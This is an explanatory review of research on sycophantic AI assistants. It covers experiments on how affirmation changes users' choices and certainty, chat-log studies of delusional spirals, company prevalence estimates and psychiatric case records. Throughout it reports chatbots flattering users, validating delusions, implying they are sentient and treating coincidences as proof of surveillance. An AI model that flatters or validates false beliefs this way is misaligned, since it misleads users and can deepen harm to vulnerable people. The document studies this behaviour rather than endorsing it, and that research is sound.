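Across the seven objective tasks, the default-like assistant made people more accurate as well as more certain, so some of their extra certainty was probably justified. With the more sycophantic assistant, certainty rose by 0.17 standard deviations without a clear improvement in accuracy. That is more worrying, but it is weak evidence of overconfidence, because errors did fall significantly with this assistant, by 0.10, before the adjustment for people and tasks, and the difference in errors between the two assistants was not significant (p = .09).

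Conlon and Schwardmann do not report certainty separately for right and wrong answers, and the averages can't show whether a chat made people surer of their mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 people get the tax bill right and are 80% sure, while the other 60 are 50% sure of wrong answers. Their average certainty is 62%. If a chat corrects ten people, who then become 80% sure, the average rises to 65% and nobody is surer of a mistake. The average also rises to 65% if the chat corrects nobody and the 60 people become 55% sure of their wrong answers. Because the default-like assistant improved accuracy, the second explanation can't fully account for its results, but the assistant could have corrected some people while making others surer of their mistakes.

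### Do people subtract the flattery they expect?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophantic advice can bring people together because they expect flattery and correct for it. In their model, the assistant has an honest estimate s of the best choice. It recommends s + β to someone who leans high and s − β to someone who leans low, where β is the amount of flattery. Users can't observe β, but they expect it to be β̄ and subtract that much. Each user then averages her original view with the corrected advice, giving the advice a weight w. The gap between the two users changes by

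w × [2(β − β̄) − original gap]

For example, one person plans to send $2 and another $1. The assistant's honest estimate is $1.50, and both people give its advice a weight of 20%. If it flatters each by 30 cents, it recommends $1.80 to the first and $1.20 to the second. If they expect this much flattery, they interpret both recommendations as $1.50 and end up sending $1.90 and $1.10, so the gap shrinks from $1 to 80 cents. If the assistant flatters them by 80 cents while they expect 30, they stay at $2 and $1, and they move apart only if it flatters them even more.

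The model fits the main results for choices. People's choices moved closer together when they used an assistant like the ones they already use, but not when the assistant flattered them more than they were used to. Choices also converged more among frequent AI users, who should have a better idea of what to expect.

However, people can converge even if they don't discount flattery. If the two people in the example took the advice at face value, they would end up at $1.96 and $1.04, still closer than before. The assistant flatters both of them, but $1.80 is less than the first person planned to send and $1.20 is more than the second planned to send. In an earlier version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann gave a simpler explanation along these lines, that the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy.

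The conversations support this simpler explanation. In one, a participant was leaning toward doing more paid counting jobs. The default-like assistant was encouraging, but it also estimated that all 20 jobs would take about 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5, and warned that they could become tedious. The participant signed up for ten. Across conversations, choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts or, in objective tasks, mentioned a number close to the right answer. Convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the assistant asked. The researchers did not vary the facts or questions independently, so these are correlations.

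Direct evidence also shows that people are bad at discounting flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how participants saw a sycophantic assistant but did not meaningfully reduce their belief that they had been right in a conflict. Without labels, people often don't notice the flattery, as in the experiments on politics and machine learning.

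The results for certainty don't fit the model well either. In the model, how much advice raises users' certainty depends on how reliable they expect it to be, not on how flattering it turns out to be. Participants didn't know which assistant they had, so both should have raised certainty equally. But on subjective tasks, the more sycophantic one raised it more. People may have taken its agreement as extra evidence that they were right, as the older research on agreement would predict.

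### What experts expected and what users wanted

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and few predicted the convergence. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the default-like assistant to be sycophantic. When asked what would happen if it was, 82.3% expected people with opposite leanings to move further apart, and only 10.0% expected them to converge as much as they did.

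Most of the experts who predicted convergence thought sycophancy would backfire, for example by making people rethink their position. That was also wrong, since more sycophancy led to less convergence. However, the survey may have exaggerated experts' pessimism, because it defined sycophancy and asked about it just before they made their predictions.

The convergence would matter less if the default-like assistant were less sycophantic than most models. To check, the researchers sent the opening messages from all 30 tasks, one for each leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind leading consumer products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the default-like assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the study's more sycophantic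 assistant. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

This comparison covered only first replies to short messages about the experiment's tasks, so it can't show how these models behave in long conversations or with stored memories of the user, which often increase agreement.

Participants slightly preferred the default-like assistant to the more sycophantic one, so these results don't suggest that user demand would push companies to make assistants more sycophantic. On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a marginally significant difference. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the share who wanted the same chatbot again by about 5 percentage points.

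People may want roughly as much flattery as they already get, and the ratings collected by Naveed and Fain are consistent with this. The 30-task experiment had no assistant less sycophantic than usual, so we can't tell from it whether people would have accepted one.

### Short tasks and long-held beliefs

Participants in the experiment had chosen their leaning only moments before the chat, and many of the tasks were unfamiliar, such as pricing a lottery ticket or valuing an invented company. Someone in that position has little reason to defend her view and may learn a lot from a few facts. A person who has believed a falsehood for years is in quite a different position. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, people who are already sure of their view give advice less weight, so the default-like assistant should do less to bring their views together.

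That doesn't mean it would push them apart. Baron and colleagues found that agreement changed confidence most when people had little evidence of their own, so unfamiliar tasks might also make affirmation more powerful. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy might have stronger effects on beliefs tied to someone's identity.

The chats were also short and impersonal. The assistants had only participants' messages to work from and were instructed to reply in about two sentences. When the researchers removed the length instruction and sent the opening messages again, replies became about twice as long but no more one-sided. Participants could earn a bonus for staying engaged, so they may have paid more attention to opposing arguments than people usually do.

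In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested how ordinary assistants affect people's political opinions. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about policies on subjects such as taxes, voting and climate. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average. A control group talked about travel.

After the policy discussions with AI, the standard deviation of people's opinions had increased by about 0.1 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it had fallen by about 0.13 in earlier structured group discussions of the same policies. The increase after the AI chats was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = .07), and the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. So ordinary assistants did not clearly polarize people on politics, but they also did not bring opinions closer together,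 as assistants had in the 30-task experiment. The two measures aren't quite the same, because overall spread can grow even while the averages of two opposing groups move closer.

### Reconciling the results with other experiments

Much of the apparent conflict with experiments that found greater certainty disappears when similar conditions are compared. The validating chatbots used by Rathje and colleagues were told to validate people, so they resembled the more sycophantic assistant more than the default-like one. Those chatbots and the more sycophantic assistant both raised certainty. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise political extremity, which fits the finding that an ordinary assistant doesn't push choices further. Every group in the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues received a reply, so those experiments don't compare an ordinary assistant with no assistant.

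Across the experiments, the balance of arguments also mattered more than warmth. One-sided facts mattered most in the political experiments that Hedrih describes. In the 30-task experiment, the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than either flattery or explicit agreement did.

The share of considerations that supported the user's leaning may explain why the more sycophantic assistant did not push choices apart, while validating chatbots made political opinions more extreme. Although the sycophantic assistant was instructed to encourage people, 23% of the considerations it raised went against their leaning. Across tasks and assistants, each additional percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with an increase of about 0.011 standard deviations in the gap between choices. If that relationship continued in a straight line, assistants would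 start to push people apart when about 80% of the considerations supported the user, and an assistant that raised only supporting ones would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations.

This is a rough extrapolation from correlations, and the threshold could differ for political or personal beliefs. But it suggests that an ordinary assistant's effect depends on whether it still mentions the other side.

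## What happens when the affirmation goes on for weeks?

No randomized trial has yet shown that weeks of affirmation make people surer of a false belief. In the trial that came closest, people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were no more certain of their views than people who talked with a neutral one. But that chatbot kept no memory between conversations. Chat logs from people who became delusional suggest that a false belief can grow when a user and a chatbot keep building on the same idea. Such conversations are a small share of all chatbot use, and it is hard to tell how many of the delusions chatbots caused.

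### How the loop works

Most experiments end after one conversation, before the user has had much chance to build on the affirmation. Over several weeks, a belief could grow in five steps:

1. The user makes a claim. For example, the woman with the fridge says that opening its door seems to cool her kitchen.
2. The assistant agrees and adds something. It suggests that she may have noticed an effect most people overlook.
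3. Her next message takes the addition for granted. She asks how to measure the overlooked effect.
4. The assistant now has a bolder claim to answer, and its earlier agreement is still in the conversation. If it disagreed, it would contradict what it had already written.
5. A memory system saves a note that she is researching a new cooling effect, and next week's conversation starts from there.

A ten-minute experiment may cover only the first two or three steps.

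Some researchers compare prolonged affirmation from a chatbot to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as a repeating cycle in which the user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cycle makes chatbots different from social media. A social media feed influences its reader mostly in one direction, while a chatbot's user shapes its replies turn by turn.

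A thermometer could show the woman with the fridge that she was wrong, but no simple test can show someone that a chatbot isn't conscious or that their new theory of physics is worthless.

### Chat logs from people who became delusional

AI sentience and pseudoscientific theories each came up in about half of the chat logs collected for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The logs came from 19 people. They or their relatives had reported psychological harm, and many of them came from a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. An AI model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

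Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of theirs, and implied they were sentient in 21.2%. One chatbot called a user's insight "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but their broad definition included summarizing what the user had said, which a good listener also does.

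Some of these beliefs developed gradually. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. Another repeatedly pasted a "ritualistic" message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality, which a memory system does automatically.

When a chatbot had just implied that it was sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer on average than after other messages. It was more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to prompt them.

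The logs can't be used to estimate how often heavy chatbot use leads to delusions, because Moore and colleagues studied only people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. Heavy users who came to no harm may have received just as much flattery.

### Who influences whom?

Mehta and colleagues used essentially the same logs to test whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. They labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then modeled how each delusional message changed the odds that later messages would be delusional too. In their model, the influence of a message fades with every turn taken by the speaker it affects. After t turns, what remains is

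β × e^(−λt)

where β is the initial strength and λ is the rate of fading. The half-life, or the time it takes for half the influence to disappear, is ln 2/λ. The model measures influence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Path of influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence over all messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
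| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly. Chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first, but became the stronger of the two after about two turns. On average, chatbots had the strongest influence on their own later messages. An influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a message will endorse a delusion.

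Chatbots and users were about equally consistent with themselves, judging by the strengths and half-lives. The chatbots' average was higher largely because they endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% for users. If the model is right, starting a new conversation should weaken a spiral, unless stored memory or the user brings the old subject back.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbots' influence on users from the model, it fit the logs significantly worse. So a chatbot's messages help predict what the user will say next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. But this doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages cause the user's. A user who already holds a belief might only hint at it until the chatbot spells it out, and then state it openly. The chatbot would then appear to have caused the belief.

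The labels could also have distorted the results. Human reviewers agreed with only 67% of the labels that marked a user message as delusional. The labeling model also received the three messages before each one, which could have made it more likely to give neighboring messages the same label. An experiment would be more convincing, but deliberately trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

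### How common is it in ordinary use?

Two AI companies have published rates from their own products. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's view of reality. A severe rating meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

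About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, got a severe rating for their potential for distortion. In 0.048%, or one in 2,100, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying so or acting on it. The second group also includes conversations with only moderate potential for distortion, so it isn't a subset of the first.

Among conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, the most common problem was that Claude validated what users already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright. The beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In some severe cases, users suspected that people were following them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". This pattern fits the loop,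 but only within single conversations, because Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

The researchers also couldn't see what users believed before the conversation or what they would have believed without it. A user who was already convinced might look like someone Claude had persuaded, and a user who adopted a false belief without saying so would go undetected. The researchers think their figure for adopted beliefs is probably a minimum.

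The study also can't show how many people have severe conversations, because its rate is per conversation, not per person. If severe conversations happened at random, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500 = 32% chance of at least one that year. But if a small group of people had most of them, nearly everyone else would have none.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that these signs appear in 0.01% of messages. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

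Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time was about 560,000 people. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same rate would now mean about 630,000 people, although the rate may have changed.

Some of those people were probably flagged by mistake. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system finds four of them but wrongly flags three others. The measured rate would be 0.07%, but three of the seven flagged users would not have these signs. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gives the same warning about rare conditions.

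Even an accurate count of ChatGPT users with symptoms of psychosis or mania wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused them. People also develop these conditions without chatbots, so some users would have symptoms even if ChatGPT had no effect. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people from before they started using it.

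### Trials that lasted for weeks

Randomized trials can test causation, but most of those lasting weeks have studied relationships and well-being. The most relevant is the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal subjects, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, so that uncritical support could be harmful.

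After the conversations, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their perspectives than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than people who used the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Sycophancy had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how favorably people rated themselves against the average person. The self-rating result differs from what Rathje and colleagues found after single political conversations.

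This is evidence against the idea that affirmation makes people steadily surer of everything, but it is weaker evidence against the loop, because the trial left out two of the loop's steps. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and participants picked from 16 subjects each time, so they didn't have to keep returning to one belief. The trial also can't show whether talking to any AI made people surer, because the group without a chatbot didn't rate its certainty after each session.

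The trial did find signs of growing reliance. People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. They also felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed. Someone who turns to a chatbot instead of a friend may miss an objection the friend would have raised.

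A larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), did find that a belief changed. In it, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal.

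The table shows how much higher people scored with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 points |
| Believing that AI really is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
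| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |

In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Their belief that AI really is conscious differed by 0.9 points between the two kinds of chatbot, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that repetition mattered, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study.

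The result is relevant because many of the delusional users believed that their chatbots were sentient. But a 4.9-point average shift is far from a delusion, and most participants still believed that AI was not conscious. Part of the difference could also come from the cold chatbot making people more skeptical. And besides affirming its users, the relationship-seeking chatbot talked as if it had feelings, which is direct, if misleading, evidence that AI is conscious.

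In half of the trial's design, the chatbot also had access to the participant's earlier conversations. This memory made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious and the chatbot 3.0 points more like a friend, but it had no significant effect on most other outcomes, so memory alone doesn't seem to do much. The trial didn't test what happens when a chatbot remembers a false belief and keeps affirming it.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

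Two other trials add little evidence about beliefs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), emotional dependence on chatbots was higher after four weeks, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a comparison group played word games for three weeks. Using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

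### Do chatbots create delusions or attract people who already have them?

In June 2025, *The New York Times* profiled several people who had come to believe that ChatGPT was channeling spirits, was revealing a secret cabal or had become sentient. Later that year, Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a medical report of a similar case. Their patient had no history of psychosis but came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

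Cases like that patient's are the main support for the view that chatbots can create fixed false beliefs. The Human Line Project says more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. Unlike a television, a chatbot can add details to a delusion and answer objections to it. Many reported cases began with ordinary use, such as help with everyday tasks, before the unusual beliefs appeared.

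The opposing view is that chatbots mostly attract people who are already becoming ill, or give their delusions a new subject. Delusions have long involved new technology. In 1919, a psychiatric paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later featured in delusions without necessarily causing them. People with no history of psychosis may still have been becoming ill before they used a chatbot, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode. Someone entering a manic episode may also sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy use could be an early symptom rather than a cause.

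Hospital records also fit this view, though they can't prove it. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. These patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so their records are better evidence about worsening illness than about new illness.

Both views can be partly right. Mehta and colleagues point out that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Whether they become a clinical problem depends on how strongly people believe them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot could therefore do serious harm by turning a passing suspicion into a firm conviction, even if the suspicion was the user's own. The chat logs support this possibility better than they support the idea that chatbots create delusions from nothing.

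"AI psychosis" isn't currently a separate diagnosis, and psychiatrists also disagree about whether it should be. The name is questionable because most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disorganized thinking that psychosis often includes. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply that AI was the cause.

They argue that a separate diagnosis could prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use, help researchers count cases consistently, and pressure companies to make their products safer. They compare it to gaming disorder, a diagnosis that drew more attention to problematic gaming after it entered the International Classification of Diseases in 2018.

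However, existing diagnoses may already cover these cases. A doctor can diagnose a brief psychotic episode and record chatbot use as a contributing factor, as with any other source of stress. A new label could also add to stigma and draw attention away from other problems linked to chatbots, such as mania, emotional dependence and worsening eating disorders. People might also interpret their own experiences through a label they had read about online or heard about from a chatbot.

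A separate diagnosis wouldn't settle whether chatbots cause delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues call for studies that follow affected people over time. Studies that began before anyone was affected would provide better evidence about cause, because they could show whether heavy use or unusual beliefs came first.

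## Who is most susceptible?

No experiment has reliably identified a type of person whose confidence rises much more than other people's when an AI affirms their beliefs. Affirmation may have a larger effect on people who like AI or see the AI adviser as objective, and frequent AI users may correct for flattery better than others. Psychiatric records suggest that the most serious harm falls on people who are already mentally ill or becoming ill, especially those in a first episode of psychosis. But most trials are too small to compare types of people, and the records include only patients whose clinicians mentioned AI in their notes.

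### Comparisons from the experiments

Cheng and colleagues searched more thoroughly than most for moderators, which are traits or circumstances that make an effect larger or smaller. In their experiments on quarrels, they asked participants about their age, gender, race, personality, attitude toward AI and experience with it, then checked whether affirmation affected some people more than others.

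A trait can predict how people answer without changing how much affirmation affects them. In the first experiment on imagined quarrels, 60-year-olds felt about 0.56 points less "in the right" on a seven-point scale than otherwise similar 20-year-olds, but the effect of affirmation did not differ significantly by age.

The table gathers the main comparisons.

| Trait | Study | Result | Strength of evidence |
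| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing the adviser as objective | Cheng and colleagues, second imagined-quarrel experiment | Affirmation raised feeling "in the right" by 0.72 points more | Weak, because people rated objectivity after reading the reply |
| Positive attitude toward AI | Cheng and colleagues, first imagined-quarrel experiment | 0.30 points more for each point on the attitude scale | Fairly strong there, but not confirmed in real quarrels |
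| Age, gender, race, personality | Cheng and colleagues | No clear difference in the effect on feeling "in the right" | Can't rule out moderate differences |
| Using AI at least weekly | Conlon and Schwardmann | Choices moved further from the first leaning (p = .02) | Suggestive |
| Using AI for personal advice or for work | Conlon and Schwardmann | Same direction, not significant (p = .41 and .16) | Inconclusive |
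| Frequent AI use | Bo and colleagues | Sycophancy made less difference to beliefs about a program | Very weak, with only 24 students |
| Disagreeing with the AI at the start | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall | Strong, but it concerns persuasion, and these people had more room to move |

The result for objectivity is hard to interpret because people who were convinced by a reply, whether affirming or critical, would probably call the adviser objective. The people who gave high ratings would then be those whose confidence had changed the most in either direction, even if seeing the adviser as objective had influenced nobody. To test whether perceived objectivity makes people more susceptible, researchers would have to vary how objective the adviser seemed before people read the reply.

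Attitude toward AI is a better candidate because it is less likely to depend on which reply a person received. In the imagined quarrels, affirmation had an average effect of 2.07 points, and a two-point difference in attitude score corresponded to a difference of about 0.6 points in that effect. Attitude made no significant difference when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew the situation themselves and relied less on their general opinion of AI.

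Most of the other differences that Cheng and colleagues found look like chance. Judging by their statistical corrections, they ran roughly 260 comparisons between kinds of people across these two experiments. If no trait mattered, about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and 12 did. The result for attitude in the imagined quarrels is an exception, because its p-value of about .0001 is much lower than chance would usually produce.

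Cheng and colleagues also found no clear gender difference in the effect of affirmation on how right people felt, although flattery in the 2008 trivia game improved only women's impressions of the computer.

### Does experience with AI protect people?

Regular AI users were, if anything, harder to mislead than other people in Conlon and Schwardmann's 30-task experiment. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least once a week, perhaps because they discount the flattery they expect.

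Two other results also suggest that more experienced AI users are less susceptible. Sycophancy made much less difference to frequent AI users in the machine-learning task, and in the first experiment on imagined quarrels, affirmation reduced willingness to repair the relationship less among more experienced users. But the first result comes from only 24 students, and the second was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is one of three comparisons by type of AI use, and a simple correction for that would raise its p-value from .02 to .06.

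Frequent users might also converge more because they trust AI more. This would be less reassuring, because people who trust the assistant more would gain more from ordinary advice but also lose more from unusually sycophantic advice. For the two people who plan to give $2 and $1, doubling the weight they give the assistant's advice from 20% to 40% makes the gap between them shrink by 40 cents instead of 20 when it flatters them as much as they expect. But if it flatters each of them by 80 cents more than they expect, the same doubling makes the gap grow by 24 cents instead of 12.

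Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing frequent and occasional users when the assistant is more sycophantic than usual. Frequent users should still do better than occasional users if they are better at discounting flattery, but worse if they trust AI more.

Experience with chatbots also doesn't give everyone the same habits. In interviews conducted by Bo and colleagues, two students said they always asked chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their ideas. Several others trusted chatbots by default, and one thought chatbots could explain things better than instructors.

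### Knowledge, education and politics

The older research on agreement suggests that people who know little about a subject should gain the most confidence when a chatbot agrees with them. The machine-learning experiment can't test this because all its participants were novices. A study comparing novices and experts would need to test both groups on the same false claims. For example, it could test electricians and people who know nothing about fridges on the claim that an open fridge cools a kitchen.

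Two of the main experiments on certainty do not show whether education or politics affects susceptibility. Batista and Griffiths recruited people aged 18 to 82 for their number game and asked about their education, gender and AI use, but report results only for each chatbot as a whole. Rathje and colleagues kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly similar in their political experiments, according to Hedrih. That makes it less likely that the average mainly reflects one party, but the parties could still have responded differently.

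It is also unclear whether susceptibility varies by culture. Cheng and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States and warn that their results may not apply where people have different social norms or expectations of AI.

### Why trials miss real differences

Detecting a difference between types of people takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect. Suppose a validating chatbot raises certainty by 5 points among people who like AI and 3 points among people who don't. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is 4 points, but the difference between the groups is only 2 points.

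To measure the average effect, researchers compare everyone who used the chatbot with everyone who didn't. If the standard deviation of certainty is σ and there are n participants, half in each condition, the uncertainty of that comparison (its standard error) is

2σ/√n

To measure the difference between types of people, they have to estimate the effect twice, each time with half the participants, and subtract one estimate from the other. The standard error is then

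4σ/√n

The difference is half as large as the average effect and its uncertainty is twice as large, so the ratio of the difference to its uncertainty is a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, restoring the original ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

With a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need 784 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point average effect, and 12,544 for the same chance of detecting the 2-point difference between subgroups. With only 784 people, their chance of detecting that difference is about 11%, and any statistically significant estimate of it would be at least 5.6 points, nearly three times the true value. Small trials therefore miss most real differences in susceptibility and overestimate the ones they find.

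By the same reasoning, the live-chat experiment on quarrels, which had 800 participants, could reliably detect a difference in effect between two equally large groups only if it was at least about 0.64 points, for example if the effect was 1.35 for women and 0.71 for men. The experiment would probably have missed a smaller but still important difference.

The 2-point difference is even harder to detect for rare traits, requiring about 35,000 people if only one participant in ten has the trait. This matters most for psychosis. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT's weekly users, a trial of 1,500 people would include about one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

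### Psychosis and mania

Hospital records can include many more people at risk than a trial can. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026 in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to see what part AI had played. They sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

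| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28 patients) | Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use (28) | Ordinary chatbot use, such as finding recipes (17) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Male | 68% | 50% | 88% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalization | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 89% | 86% | 94% |

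The researchers conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But most of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened had already received psychiatric medication or outpatient treatment. The researchers judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the patients and brought on new symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy.

First episodes may have been so common for other reasons. Clinicians may ask new patients more questions about daily life, and so be more likely to learn about chatbot use. First episodes also tend to occur in young adults, who may use chatbots more. The groups were also so small that the study could easily have missed real differences in clinical history. For example, the rates of earlier hospitalization were 57% and about 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

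A Danish study of about 54,000 people with diagnosed mental illnesses found 38 patients whom AI use may have harmed. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Futurism reports that the pattern seemed strongest in patients prone to delusions or mania, and that long, intensive use appeared particularly harmful.

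Those 38 Danish patients are about one in 1,400, while the 28 at Vanderbilt are about one in 7,700. The studies don't show how many of the patients used a chatbot, so neither figure measures the risk of using one. The Danish figure also covers more kinds of harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks many more cases have gone undetected. He argues in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that there is already enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

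A chatbot can support a delusion that began for another reason. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes such a case. Someone in a manic state may already feel certain they have made a great discovery, so a chatbot's agreement could remove one of their few remaining reasons for doubt.

There seem to be no published experiments with people prone to delusions that could show whether they respond more strongly to affirmation than others do. *Technological folie à deux* instead describes simulated conversations that began with a user suspecting that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The simulated user showed biases such as looking for confirmation, and the chatbot tended to agree. An AI model rated how paranoid each message was, from 1 to 10, and the ratings rose as the two sides reinforced each other. This shows how a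 vulnerable person could be drawn in, but not whether real people with paranoid thoughts behave like the simulated user.

### Isolation, attachment and adolescence

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and commentaries, lists social isolation and a tendency to dismiss contrary evidence among the proposed risk factors.

But isolation can also be an early symptom of psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. He was already withdrawn when he came to the clinic, and only later began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His isolation may have made the chatbot more influential, but the illness may also have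 caused both his isolation and his heavy chatbot use.

Some isolated people have good reasons to value validation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), the users who appreciated ChatGPT's agreement often had low self-esteem, were dealing with trauma, or lacked supportive friends and family. Many said it had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis. People who have doubted their own judgment for years may be right to trust it more. Validation could also mislead them more easily when they are wrong, but the study relied on users' own accounts and didn't measure whether their beliefs were accurate.

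Cause and effect are also unclear for emotional attachment. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covered 119 articles, reports that people with signs of dependency on chatbots tend to have more mental health symptoms. Distress could lead people to depend on a chatbot, or dependency could add to their distress. The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab concerned psychological and social effects such as loneliness and dependence, so it can't show how attachment affects false beliefs.

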